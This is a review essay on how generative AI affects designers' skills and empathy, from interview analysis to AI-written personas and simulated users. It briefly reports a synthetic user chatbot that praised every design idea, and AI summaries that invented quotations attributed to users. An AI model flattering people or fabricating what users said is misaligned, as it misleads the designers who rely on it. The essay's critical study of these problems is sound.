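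It's less clear that the professionals thought harder. On average they asked or searched for drawbacks 5.6 times with FlexMind and 0.5 times with ChatGPT, but they thought of about as many drawbacks themselves with either tool (1.5 and 1.7). Most of the extra criticism came from the software. They added slightly more solutions of their own with FlexMind, though that could be chance. They had to choose which drawbacks to pursue, and they typically waited over a minute between actions, which suggests they were reading.

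Yang and colleagues argue that FlexMind works partly by getting people to develop ideas further. They traced the steps that led to each idea in a sample. In their model, each extra step went with a rating 0.59 points higher with ChatGPT, but only 0.16 points higher with FlexMind (0.59 − 0.43). So developing an idea for longer made little difference among FlexMind's users. Their better ratings may owe more to having more ideas to choose from, since people saw about 63 possible solutions with FlexMind and 18 with ChatGPT.

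Yang and colleagues did not test the professionals without the tool afterwards, so FlexMind may produce better ideas without making people any better at finding flaws themselves. Kumar and colleagues' results are a reason to check, because their guidance was also meant to make people think.

### Skills that take years to build

These experiments cannot show whether professional designers lose skill over years of using AI. Most lasted less than two hours, and the participants were mainly students or people recruited online. Few people train for tasks like thinking of uses for a tyre, but designers train for years to draw, judge a layout or find the problem behind a complaint. Those trained skills might fade slowly or hardly at all. A drop after ten minutes of AI use might be gone the next morning, and normal scores after a week don't rule out a slow decline.

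Students who always have a chatbot generate the first ideas may never learn to do it themselves. Testing them before and after they use AI would miss this problem because they would have no earlier skill to lose. Researchers would have to compare them with students who learned without AI.

Removing the tool is also only half of the test for over-reliance. Designers seldom lose access to AI, but they often receive plausible output that is wrong for the job, so the other half is whether they notice. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked students to pick the most creative idea from their own lists. On most days, students with ChatGPT were no better at choosing than those without it, although they had much better ideas to choose from.

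A stronger study would test designers' unaided work before they adopt AI and again years later, alongside designers who never adopt it. Researchers can make a before-and-after comparison from ordinary records. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) lists a study that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors' centres introduced software for spotting polyps, 795 before and 648 after. Such a comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes over the same period, and the software was not generative. A comparison group of designers would now be hard to find, since most already use AI.

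## AI as a helper in understanding users: empathy maps and interview analysis

Designers can also hand AI part of the work of understanding users. One common tool for that work is the empathy map, on which a team sets out what a user says, thinks, does and feels, as Matrix Marketing Group's *Empathy Mapping* describes it. A map for one passenger at the ticket machine might look like this:

| Part of the map | Entry |
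|---|---|
| Says | "I usually get my daughter to book it." |
| Does | Lets two people go ahead of her before she starts |
| Thinks | The screen will reset before I find my card |
| Feels | Embarrassed about holding up the queue |

A designer can take the first two entries straight from a recording. The other two are guesses about the passenger's mind, so they depend on cognitive empathy and can be wrong.

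### From interviews to themes

The material for understanding users usually comes from interviews. In a design course at the University of Oklahoma, for example, students turn interview data into empathy maps, diagrams of the steps in a task, and personas, which describe invented people who represent groups of users.

Researchers often use thematic analysis when they have many interviews. A researcher who has interviewed 15 passengers reads each transcript, marks the remarks that seem to matter and gives each a short label, such as "fear of the queue". They group similar labels, often as sticky notes on a shared online board, and name each group as a theme. Then they go back to the transcripts to check that the passengers' words support each theme.

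Candello, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Use of GenAI for UX Research in Software Development*, interviewed 12 user researchers, four designers and five product managers at one large technology company. Some researchers analysed users' remarks alone in a spreadsheet, using themes they had prepared in advance. Others sorted the remarks with their team and let the themes emerge. AI can now do any of these steps, from labelling a remark to filling in an empathy map.

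### Three chatbots with different personalities

*The Impact of AI Chatbot Personality Traits on the Empathize Phase* (2025) assigned each of 60 design students a chatbot with a positive, neutral or negative personality. Each student completed an empathy map with the chatbot, and the study measured their emotions and empathy before and after.

Empathy rose significantly among students who used the positive or neutral chatbot, and it rose most with the positive one. The negative chatbot lowered students' positive mood, and the empathy maps they made with it were more stereotyped and fitted the user's situation less accurately.

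Every student had a chatbot, so the experiment compares chatbots with one another and cannot show that AI raises empathy. Filling in an empathy map already involves thinking about another person, so students might have reported the same rise after doing it on paper. Students were also asked about their empathy again right after the exercise, and may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. The results would look much the same if the exercise works without AI, the two pleasanter chatbots added nothing, and the negative one made the exercise less effective.

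The differences between the chatbots are more informative, because they suggest that a chatbot's manner can affect both the designer's mood and the empathy map. A gloomy chatbot might make students put in less effort, or it might just supply harsh remarks about the user that students copy down.

### Students with a chatbot and students without one

*From Imagination to Simulation* (Karl, 2026) compares master's students who used a conversational AI with students who did not. The 22 participants, from creative fields, worked on the problem of homelessness in Barcelona and also answered the parts of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index that measure cognitive empathy.

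The two groups had similar scores beforehand. Afterwards, students who had used AI averaged 2.39 on the fantasy part, compared with 3.00 for those who had not (p = 0.029). The AI users' perspective-taking fell too, but that could be due to chance. When they talked through their work afterwards, they used fewer phrases such as "I imagine" and "I feel". They also came up with more practical solutions.

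Karl argues that people let the chatbot do the tiring work of picturing someone else's life, then mistake reading its text for imagining that life themselves. The evidence for this is thin. A Holm–Bonferroni correction for just the two parts of the questionnaire would raise the p-value for fantasy from 0.029 to 0.058, which is no longer significant. The fantasy statements also concern fictional characters, and one session on homelessness is unlikely to change how someone reads novels, so the lower score may reflect how the students felt about themselves at the time. Students may also have said "I imagine" less often because they had picked up the chatbot's flatter style, a possibility Karl raises too.

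### By hand, then with Claude

In the pilot study *Efficiency and Empathy* (2026), 17 undergraduates on a user experience course did two rounds of user research. They analysed the first by traditional methods and the second with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Fourteen (82%) thought Claude made it faster to pull the data together and find insights. Six (35%) felt less connected to the users.

As in Krajcer and colleagues' study, everyone used AI second, so some of the speed may have come from practice. The weaker connection could also have come about because the second round felt like a repeat of the first, or because the second set of users was less interesting.

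The class was also very small. If these students were typical, the share of design students who would feel less connected could plausibly be from about 17% to 59%, and the share who would find Claude faster could be from about 59% to 94%.

Feeling connected to people is different from understanding them, so researchers would need a test of empathic accuracy to find out whether Claude's help made students worse at understanding users.

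The pilot shows that some students notice a loss, which is a good reason to run a larger experiment. It recommends that courses keep traditional user research compulsory and add AI for efficiency. That seems a sensible precaution, though nobody tested it against other ways of teaching.

### Does slow reading build empathy?

The six students' complaint fits a common argument for analysing interviews by hand. Its steps are roughly these:

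1. Understanding what another person thinks and feels takes sustained mental effort.
2. Designers make much of that effort while they read and sort interviews.
3. An AI summary lets them skip the reading.
4. The summary does not give them what they would have got from the reading.
5. So designers who rely on summaries understand users less well.

The claim about effort has some support in psychology. Karl draws on a model in which cognitive empathy is slow, analytical and demanding. But some of the effort in analysing interviews has little to do with empathy. A researcher who labels a fifteenth remark about small text, for instance, probably learns nothing new about the passengers.

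There is less evidence that designers build empathy while reading. Some experienced researchers told Candello and colleagues that organising their material for an AI tool made them so familiar with it that finishing by hand was more efficient. Handling the material evidently teaches people what it contains, but that is only part of understanding the interviewee.

Reading a transcript already puts a designer one step away from the user. Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Killing User Experience* objects that AI does not "stand in the rain watching customers struggle", but this is a better argument for observing users in person than for reading transcripts slowly.

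*Exploring the Role of Big Data in Designers' Empathy and Problem Definition* (2025) reports an experiment that comes close to testing whether computer summaries reduce empathy, although it did not involve generative AI. Professional designers had to define a problem facing Generation Z. A control group received qualitative data about users. The other designers received the same data plus a computer analysis that counted words in a large body of users' text and grouped them into topics. These designers scored significantly lower on the Personal Experience part of an empathy questionnaire (p = 0.028), and their ratings of how easy it was to define the problem varied less.

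Both groups had the qualitative data, so the extra analysis didn't replace it. Perhaps the charts drew attention away from individual people. But this difference is in one part of a self-rated questionnaire, and with several parts tested, one could differ by chance.

A lead researcher in Candello and colleagues' interviews called people "cognitive misers" who feel that the work is already done once an AI has produced something. People who would otherwise have read the interview transcripts may therefore skip them. But a product manager in the same study joined interviews only when there was time, which was less and less often. Without an AI summary, someone like that might have only a colleague's slides, or nothing at all, so the summary could add to what they know about users.

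### What a summary leaves out

Akhtar (2026), in *Between Algorithm (AI) and Intuition (Human)*, tested what AI misses in 20 students' answers to questions about video-conferencing software. The study compared a designer's close reading of the answers with an analysis by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

Claude quickly counted the features students mentioned. It also picked out a suggestion from only one student, to dictate chat messages instead of typing them, which a tired reader could easily miss.

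But when students commented on features for setting an agenda, Claude treated a student who called them a definite "must have" and one who only thought they would help as equally positive. When a student wrote that teachers don't encourage group discussions, Claude recorded this as a request for more prominent breakout rooms. The designer read it as a criticism of the teaching, which changing the breakout rooms wouldn't fix. Similarly, a summary might turn a passenger's comment that "there's never anyone here" into a request for a help button. Claude also missed that no student had mentioned accidentally showing something private while sharing a screen. The designer noticed because people in offices often worry about it.

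Akhtar concludes that generative AI cannot read subtext, which is too strong a claim to base on one test. The request was for themes with supporting quotations, not for signs of doubt or missing topics, and a newer model with better instructions might find those too. The designer's reading is also not a reliable standard for comparison. For example, Akhtar interprets a student's remark that the interface needs "some minute tweaks" as polite frustration, but does not report asking the student what they meant.

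Even the counts are uncertain. The paper reports in one place that 18 of the 20 students (90%) preferred dark mode, and in another that Claude quickly found that 75% did. The answers total about 4,500 words, which a designer can read in about 20 minutes, so there is little reason not to read them all.

Two people also read the same interview differently, so it is not necessarily a loss when an AI's reading differs from a person's. Candello and colleagues tested an AI model's readings with four user researchers and two of their interview transcripts. They had the model label one statement at a time rather than summarize the whole interview, then grouped the labels and had the model name each group. The researchers rated almost 80% of the labels as a good or great match for the statement.

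The team then measured how far two analysts agreed by dividing the number of labels they shared by the total number of different labels they used. For example, if one person labels a passenger's remark "time pressure" and "embarrassment", and another labels it "time pressure" and "small text", they share one label out of three, so their agreement is 0.33. On average, agreement was 0.51 between two people and 0.41 between a person and the AI (p = 0.027). The AI therefore agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, though the people also differed a good deal. The same AI model wrote the AI's labels and judged which labels matched, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

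The AI also labelled some statements that the human analysts had left unlabelled. In one transcript it proposed 21 such labels; one researcher accepted eight of them and another accepted 16. The researchers rated the names and summaries of the groups lower than the individual labels. This matters because a busy reader is most likely to read only the names and summaries.

### Where the saved time goes

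The usual reply to the argument for slow reading is that designers can use the time AI saves to meet more users. Suppose a one-hour interview takes three hours to analyse by hand, or one hour with AI, including checking. In 40 hours, the designer of the ticket machine could interview 10 passengers and analyse the transcripts by hand, or interview 20 and use AI. With AI, the designer would hear from twice as many people but spend a third as long on each transcript. If the extra 10 include the first passenger who cannot see the screen at all, meeting more people may well be worth the shorter analysis.

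People who argue that AI gives designers more time for empathy often mean time saved on tasks other than interview analysis. Duke University's *Beyond the Artifact* (2026) expresses the hope that AI will cut the time designers spend on implementation by two-thirds, leaving more for "better research, deeper empathy, and more thoughtful architecture". In *User Experience Design Professionals' Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an interviewed designer similarly hoped that spending less time learning new tools would leave more for understanding users. These are reasons to let AI draw screens or explain software, but not to let it read the interviews.

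AI may also save less time on analysis than the example assumes. Giff, Giff and Dogan (2026), in *Generative AI in developing User Experience Research Point of View*, note that user researchers often find their work more intense with generative AI, because they have to write prompts, clean data and check results. One senior researcher in Candello and colleagues' study said summaries missed important points and wondered whether AI saved time. In a survey by User Interviews, a company that recruits people for research, 48% of respondents named speed as a benefit of AI, but having to check its accuracy slowed them down.

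AI can process a large amount of material quickly. Microsoft Design's *AI-Accelerated Research* describes how a research lead at Anthropic, which makes Claude, used AI to go through hundreds of sales calls for a team planning advertising campaigns. No one would have read them all, so AI let the team hear from customers they would otherwise have ignored. But the calls were old recordings, and the analysis didn't involve meeting any more customers.

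There is little evidence that designers would use the time AI saves them to meet users. Respondents to the User Interviews survey said that AI often let them spend more time on the strategic implications of their findings, which is desk work. Managers could also set earlier deadlines, and the people Candello and colleagues interviewed were already under pressure to fit research into short development cycles. Students at the Politecnico di Milano hand part of their research to AI, and *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* suggests that they may find research too complex and slow, or may not value it much as part of design. Students who don't value research are unlikely to spend the time they save on more of it.

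None of these sources reports how many users designers met before and after they began to use AI. That number would be easy to get from a company's records, and it would test the reply more directly than asking people whether they feel they have more time.

### What practitioners say

Li and colleagues interviewed 20 user experience designers in Europe and the United States between April and July 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. All of them believed that human designers had abilities AI lacked, including empathy for users, and they saw AI as an assistant for repetitive work. This is evidence of how designers saw themselves at the time, but people are poor judges of their own empathy, and designers had an interest in believing that software could not replace it.

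They were less sure that they would keep this ability. One feared becoming an editor of AI's output and "gradually losing my design superpower", which included empathy with users. A senior designer pointed out that empathy matures over years of practice, and asked how junior designers would develop it if AI took over the tasks they needed to practise on. Yet the same person was one of five who wanted AI to help label and sort raw data from user studies, a task junior designers could learn from. Sorting remarks may be a chore for an experienced designer, but a beginner may still be learning how people talk about their problems and could lose more by leaving the sorting to AI.

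By the 2025 study, many of the people Candello and colleagues spoke to had tried AI on real interviews, and their complaints were more specific. Most did not trust it to produce insights. It missed nuances, gave different answers each time, and sometimes attributed to users things they had never said. A made-up quotation is especially harmful on an empathy map because it goes under "says", the part that people treat as fact. One researcher called the output "just fluff" but said they would have thought it sounded great if they hadn't known the product.

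The user researchers worried about losing nuance, empathy and non-verbal information such as tone of voice. They wanted each theme linked to the passages behind it so they could check and correct it. The product managers were more hopeful and mostly wanted short summaries for clients and colleagues. Only two of the five mentioned thematic analysis, and only when asked, and one of them said the term was new.

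These are the views of 21 people at one company, so they may not be typical. But the split matters for empathy, because the people who most wanted summaries also spent the least time with the interviews. One product manager even wanted AI to "act as a user" and comment on a product.

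## AI in the place of users: generated personas and simulated interviews

The product manager who wanted AI to "act as a user" was asking for more than a summary of interviews. A language model can invent a user, write that person's profile and answer questions in character, so a team can simulate an interview without meeting a real user.

The practice grew out of the persona, a description of an invented person who stands for a group of users. After interviewing 15 older passengers, the ticket machine's designers might write a profile of "Margaret, 74", who visits her sister by train once a month and hates keeping people waiting. They can ask whether a new screen would work for Margaret, which is easier than arguing about "the user". If they skip the interviews and write the profile from their own assumptions, the result is called a proto-persona, which is quick to make but only as accurate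 as those assumptions.

### How a model writes a persona and answers for it

For *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) generated user personas in two steps. They first asked GPT-4o for ten outlines, each with a name, age, occupation, skills, motivations and attitude to technology. They then gave each outline back to the model to expand. Neither step used information about any particular user. The model adds details that tend to occur together in the text it learned from.

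To turn a profile into a synthetic user, a designer puts it into a chatbot's instructions and tells the chatbot to answer as that person. According to *Synthetic users* (Gu, Chandrasegaran and Lloyd, 2025), language models can imitate many personalities because their training text is full of characters. For each question, the model uses the profile and the conversation so far to generate a likely reply. If a designer asks a synthetic user when she last gave up on a ticket machine, the reply may describe a rainy morning and a missed train as if from memory, but the events are invented.

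### Five personas in six minutes

Ayach, Lameirão and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Proto-Personas through Prompt Engineering*, tried using ChatGPT to write proto-personas for a real project, a web application to help state attorneys find cases and analyse documents. Nineteen members of the project team, mostly software professionals, each entered the same series of prompts. The prompts explained the task, described the product and its scope, and supplied a template for the profiles. The last told ChatGPT to act as a designer and write at least five proto-personas.

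Generating the proto-personas with AI took about six minutes per person. One participant estimated that this had cut one or two days of work to an hour, though nobody wrote proto-personas by hand for comparison. The team then merged the results into a few shared profiles and used them to plan the product.

The 19 participants answered a questionnaire about three kinds of empathy for the proto-personas. All of them agreed with the statements on cognitive empathy. On affective empathy, 32% were neutral and 15% disagreed, so nearly half reported no emotional connection. On behavioural empathy, which means showing in one's actions or words that one understands another person, 21% disagreed and nobody agreed completely.

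The unanimous result is weaker evidence of cognitive empathy than it seems. One statement in Ayach and colleagues' questionnaire was that the participant could make sense of the proto-persona despite knowing that an AI had written it. A participant could agree with that after reading any clear profile, even one that was wrong about attorneys. The questionnaire measured how well people understood a text, whereas cognitive empathy in design means understanding the users.

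Some participants questioned the content of the personas. One said the needs, goals and behaviour of the different personas read like the same thing in different words. Another thought the profiles suited a general system for legal documents better than one for attorneys. A third noticed that no persona had any limitation, which made it hard to think about accessibility, although a colleague said the exercise had prompted the team to consider it. This team had two legal experts and visiting attorneys who could correct such mistakes, but teams often use proto-personas because they have no such people to ask.

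### Can readers tell who wrote a persona?

Lazik and colleagues compared their ten GPT-4o personas with ten that specialists in human-computer interaction wrote without AI. The 54 online participants rated all 20 personas on seven-point scales without knowing which were AI-generated.

Readers could often tell the two kinds of persona apart, but far from always (the effect size was about 0.41, where researchers usually call 0.3 medium and 0.5 large). Readers rated the AI personas as clearer, more informative, more consistent and more positive, but also more stereotypical. The two kinds did not differ significantly in believability, so a stereotypical persona can be as convincing as a less predictable one.

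The AI personas were all between 27 and 50 years old and had office jobs in technology, business or management. One was a digital marketer who spent her free time trying out marketing strategies. The specialists' personas ranged in age from 10 to 72 and included a firefighter, an unemployed person and several retirees. The ticket machine's designers would learn more from one of these retirees, Henriette, who had left a smartphone from her daughter in a drawer for three years.

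The prompt named no product or audience, so part of this narrowness came from the request. A designer can get older passengers by asking for them, but has to know in advance which groups to ask for. The experiment also can't show which set was more accurate, since the specialists invented their personas too, and half of the specialists had never written one before.

### An interview with Alice

For *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic*, Deep, Bharadhidasan and Kocaballi (2025) built a synthetic user that designers could talk to aloud. GPT-4 wrote a profile of Alice Rivera, who owns a sustainable restaurant. The researchers then told it to answer as Alice in short, first-person replies, with fillers such as "umm" and no disclaimers. These instructions made the replies sound more human without adding any information about restaurant owners.

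Eight professional designers each spent 30 to 40 minutes interviewing the chatbot, developing ideas with it and showing it sketches of screens. Their median usefulness rating was 6 out of 7. They valued being able to start immediately, without finding participants or arranging meetings.

The software did least well at the interview itself. Designers gave a median rating of 4 to the statement that its interview answers were not repetitive, compared with 6 for its comments on sketches. A sketch gives the model something specific to respond to, while an open question about running a restaurant invites general answers. But the software sometimes described features that weren't in the sketches.

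The designers' main complaint was that the chatbot responded positively to every idea. When one asked whether a two-hour session on organic farming would bring in customers, it replied that the session could be "really effective" but did not mention staff, cost or how often the restaurant could hold one. When another proposed a loyalty scheme with game-like rewards, it answered, "I love that idea!" A senior designer pointed out that people in real tests give a lot of negative feedback, which is often the helpful part.

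Companies tune chatbots to give answers that people prefer, which may explain the enthusiasm, though Deep and colleagues did not test the cause. A designer can ask the chatbot for objections, but those are invented too. If it complains on request about the cost of a loyalty scheme, the designer still doesn't know whether restaurant owners worry about that cost.

Less experienced designers may be more easily convinced. The four with less than five years' experience gave the statement "I believe Alice is a real person" a median rating of 6, while the other four gave it a median of 4. Groups of four are too small to establish a difference. All eight knew that Alice was software, so their ratings probably reflect how lifelike the conversation felt.

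### How often anyone checks

Ratings of clarity or usefulness do not show whether a persona resembles the people it stands for. Amin, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI*, reviewed 81 articles published between 2022 and 2025 and found no clear evaluation in 37 of them. Another 25 relied on human judges, who often rated qualities such as credibility and clarity. Only nine articles compared the personas with an outside standard, and in some of those the standard was a theoretical type of person instead of data about real people. A few articles used the same model to write and judge the personas.

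Comparisons of AI personas with real data have had very different results. One project found that its personas matched survey data on consumers' preferences with 89% accuracy. Another compared AI personas of technology professionals with LinkedIn profiles and found that about 72% of the personas had attended elite universities, against about 9% of the real people. A design team can't tell how well a persona matches real users just by reading it.

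About half of the 81 articles reviewed used real user data to create their personas, but real data doesn't guarantee accurate personas. The review also cites research in which models exaggerated the traits of marginalised groups, for example by portraying people with physical disabilities mainly as wheelchair users.

### Scoring guesses against users' own reports

Empathic accuracy allows a more direct check, because it is measured against the person's own account. *How accurate are designers in inferring the thoughts and feelings of users?* (Chang-Arana, Hölttä-Otto and Jussila, 2024) cites earlier research that found accuracy of 20–30% among friends, among strangers and between therapists and clients. *Reading the User's Mind* (Chang-Arana, Surma-aho and colleagues, 2020) found that designers inferred users' design-related thoughts and feelings more accurately than unrelated ones.

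*Reading Users' Minds from What They Say* (Zhu, Chong and colleagues, 2024) compared designers with language models. Each of 24 users wrote a comment about a product they had bought or planned to buy, such as a vacuum cleaner or headphones. They then wrote down what they wanted to do with it, the steps involved, and the wider aims in life it served. They also rated how far the product met 13 psychological needs, such as security and autonomy. Twenty designers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tried to guess these answers from the comments.

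Software scored the written guesses by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same meaning. One user liked a small portable charger but complained that it lost power when not in use:

| Type of goal | The user's own account | A designer's guess | GPT-4's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Charge a phone on the go without using much space | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Steps | Charge it fully before a trip and carry a cable | 0.54 | 0.58 |
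| Wider aim | Stay connected and feel safe | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Across all the comments, GPT-4 did about as well as the designers and better on some kinds of goals. GPT-3.5 guessed goals well but struggled with psychological needs. Prompts that made the models imagine the user's situation first or consider several lines of reasoning did not improve the scores overall.

Most people who buy a portable charger want to charge a phone while travelling, so a model could score well from general knowledge of chargers without learning anything about the particular user. This makes the result less impressive. Zhu and colleagues found that longer comments did not lead to better guesses, and they suggest that much of the necessary information came from what the guesser already knew. They did not test how well GPT-4 would do if told only the type of product.

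The designers were not a very strong comparison either, since 45% had little or no experience of user research. Most participants were connected with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might well do better.

Zhu and colleagues' models also interpreted a real person's words. With a synthetic user such as Alice, a model has to generate the words too, so GPT-4's success at interpreting comments is no evidence that an invented user's comments are realistic.

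Fabunmi, Halgamuge and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Predicting Empathic Accuracy*, examine a different use of AI, replacing the human raters who compare designers' guesses with users' reports. That could make such studies cheaper. But none of these studies gave designers an AI tool and tested whether their own guesses improved, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

### Is empathy a matter of being right?

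Zhu and colleagues argue that designers need to know users' goals and needs, and that this knowledge can be checked against users' own reports. If a model matches those reports as closely as designers do, it could take over part of the work of empathy for thousands of users at once.

Designers need to know what users want, but it is doubtful that users' own reports are the right measure. Zhu and colleagues concede that someone may lose points for correctly identifying a motive the user isn't aware of, and they suggest letting users judge the guesses. The evidence that a model can match designers at inferring what users want covers only written comments about everyday products, where general knowledge may be enough. The argument also concerns only cognitive empathy.

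Li and Hölttä-Otto argue in *Empathy Beyond Accuracy*, a short position paper for a 2026 workshop, that accuracy should not be the main goal of empathy. Designers never fully capture what users think and feel, and their accuracy varies with the person and the situation. In their view, good designs come from re-creating parts of a user's experience and building something new on them, which takes contact, conversation and time. A language model produces a fluent account at once, without any experience behind it, so designers may mistake it for full understanding. The paper calls this an "illusion of completeness".

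The low scores of friends and therapists support the claim that empathy is incomplete. But accuracy still matters, because a designer who understands a third of what a passenger feels could benefit from understanding half. The claim about interpretation is plausible, since users rarely describe the product they need, but Li and Hölttä-Otto propose no test for telling a good interpretation from a bad one.

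The illusion is a real risk because readers found stereotypical AI personas as believable as human-written ones. However, a persona that a colleague made up can also create false confidence. Li and Hölttä-Otto raise a better objection to AI in particular. A model infers what is likely from patterns in its data, but designers often need to understand people who don't fit those patterns. They quote the philosophical idea that empathy honours a person's "right to be an exception".

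Li and Dow, in *User-Led Storytelling with Generative AI Artifacts to Promote Empathic Design*, think the other proposals leave too much to the designer. In their view, users are the experts on their own experience, but designers usually choose which parts to present and how. Designers often use storyboards, sequences of pictures that show someone using a product. Most users can't draw one, but with an image generator they could describe what happened, get a set of pictures and correct each one.

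Li and Dow have built such a tool and plan to compare it with the usual practice of showing users a designer's storyboard, but they have no results yet. They intend to ask users how well they could express themselves and designers how much empathy they felt. Designers can feel strong empathy for users they understand poorly, so the comparison would be more informative if designers also had to guess what the users had been thinking.

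### A passenger with a tremor

Suppose a designer with steady hands is working on a ticket machine for a passenger whose hands shake. The passenger rests her palm on the edge of the screen to steady herself, and the machine registers it as a touch and selects the wrong station. She also worries that the people behind her think she is drunk.

A chatbot asked to predict her problems would probably suggest larger buttons and more time, and perhaps mention embarrassment. These suggestions take a minute to get and are useful to a designer who has never thought about tremors. But larger buttons would not stop her palm from choosing a station. An empathic accuracy test might reveal the mistake, but only if the designers recruited a passenger like her who knew what her palm was doing.

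A designer who followed Li and Hölttä-Otto would go and watch her buy a ticket. The designer still would not know what living with a tremor is like, but might notice her palm and think of adding a ledge below the screen to rest it on. She might never have asked for a ledge, which is why the designer's interpretation matters. But interpretation can't establish whether the ledge works, so the designer has to let her try it.

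With Li and Dow's tool, the passenger would tell the story herself. She could include the man behind her and the look on his face, which an observer might miss. If the image generator drew her in a wheelchair, she would see the mistake and correct it, whereas a designer reading an AI persona might accept a similar mistake. But she could easily leave out the palm if she had never noticed it. The tool would also have to accept speech, since typing a description may be as hard for her as using the ticket machine.

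Of the three, only the chatbot can help before the designer has met anyone with a tremor, so it may be best used to prepare for that meeting. Watching her and letting her tell the story would each reveal things the other would miss.

### Tying a synthetic user to real evidence

Some researchers try to make synthetic users more reliable by giving them information about real people, for example by interviewing a person and having a model answer as that person would. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested this with 46 adults. Each typed answers to an AI interviewer for about an hour, then made choices in 25 everyday dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted their choices from the transcripts.

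| What GPT-5 or the researchers used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The interview made practically no difference, and any gain was unlikely to exceed about three percentage points. The researchers had another AI model examine the wrong predictions, and in 85% of cases it found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types, so they contained information about the person, but not the kind that determines what they choose in a dilemma.

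Moral dilemmas are harder to predict than ticket purchases, and the interviews covered a person's life in general, not the dilemmas. An interview about train travel would ask directly about buying tickets. Still, the result is a reason not to build a synthetic Margaret from a general conversation and then ask her to choose between two new machines. Su and colleagues also cite an experiment in which agents based on two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers fairly well, so the value of an interview seems to depend on what the model has to predict.

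Another way is to restrict what the synthetic user can say. *PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes a prototype that searches a store of real customer material, such as social media posts, each time a designer asks a question. The model may make only claims that the retrieved material supports, with links to the sources. If the search finds too little, the output states that there is no evidence instead of giving an unsupported answer.

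Truss, who works at Adobe, gathered feedback from 14 experts in user research, design, product management and AI strategy. They liked that the answers linked to sources and showed where there were gaps, but worried that the answers could still go slightly beyond the evidence. The study did not test whether the answers were correct.

PersonaCite can also simulate customers' reactions to a new feature or draft screen, which several of the experts found especially valuable. These simulations have the least evidence behind them, because customers haven't yet posted about the new design. The software can report what people disliked about similar designs, but any prediction about the new one is a guess.

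Truss also proposes attaching a "provenance card" to each persona, listing where the data came from, the period it covers, how many people it represents and which topics it leaves out. If the ticket machine's designers asked such a persona about tremors and it had no evidence, they would know whom to interview next. They could not learn from the card about passengers who have stopped using the machine and never posted about it.
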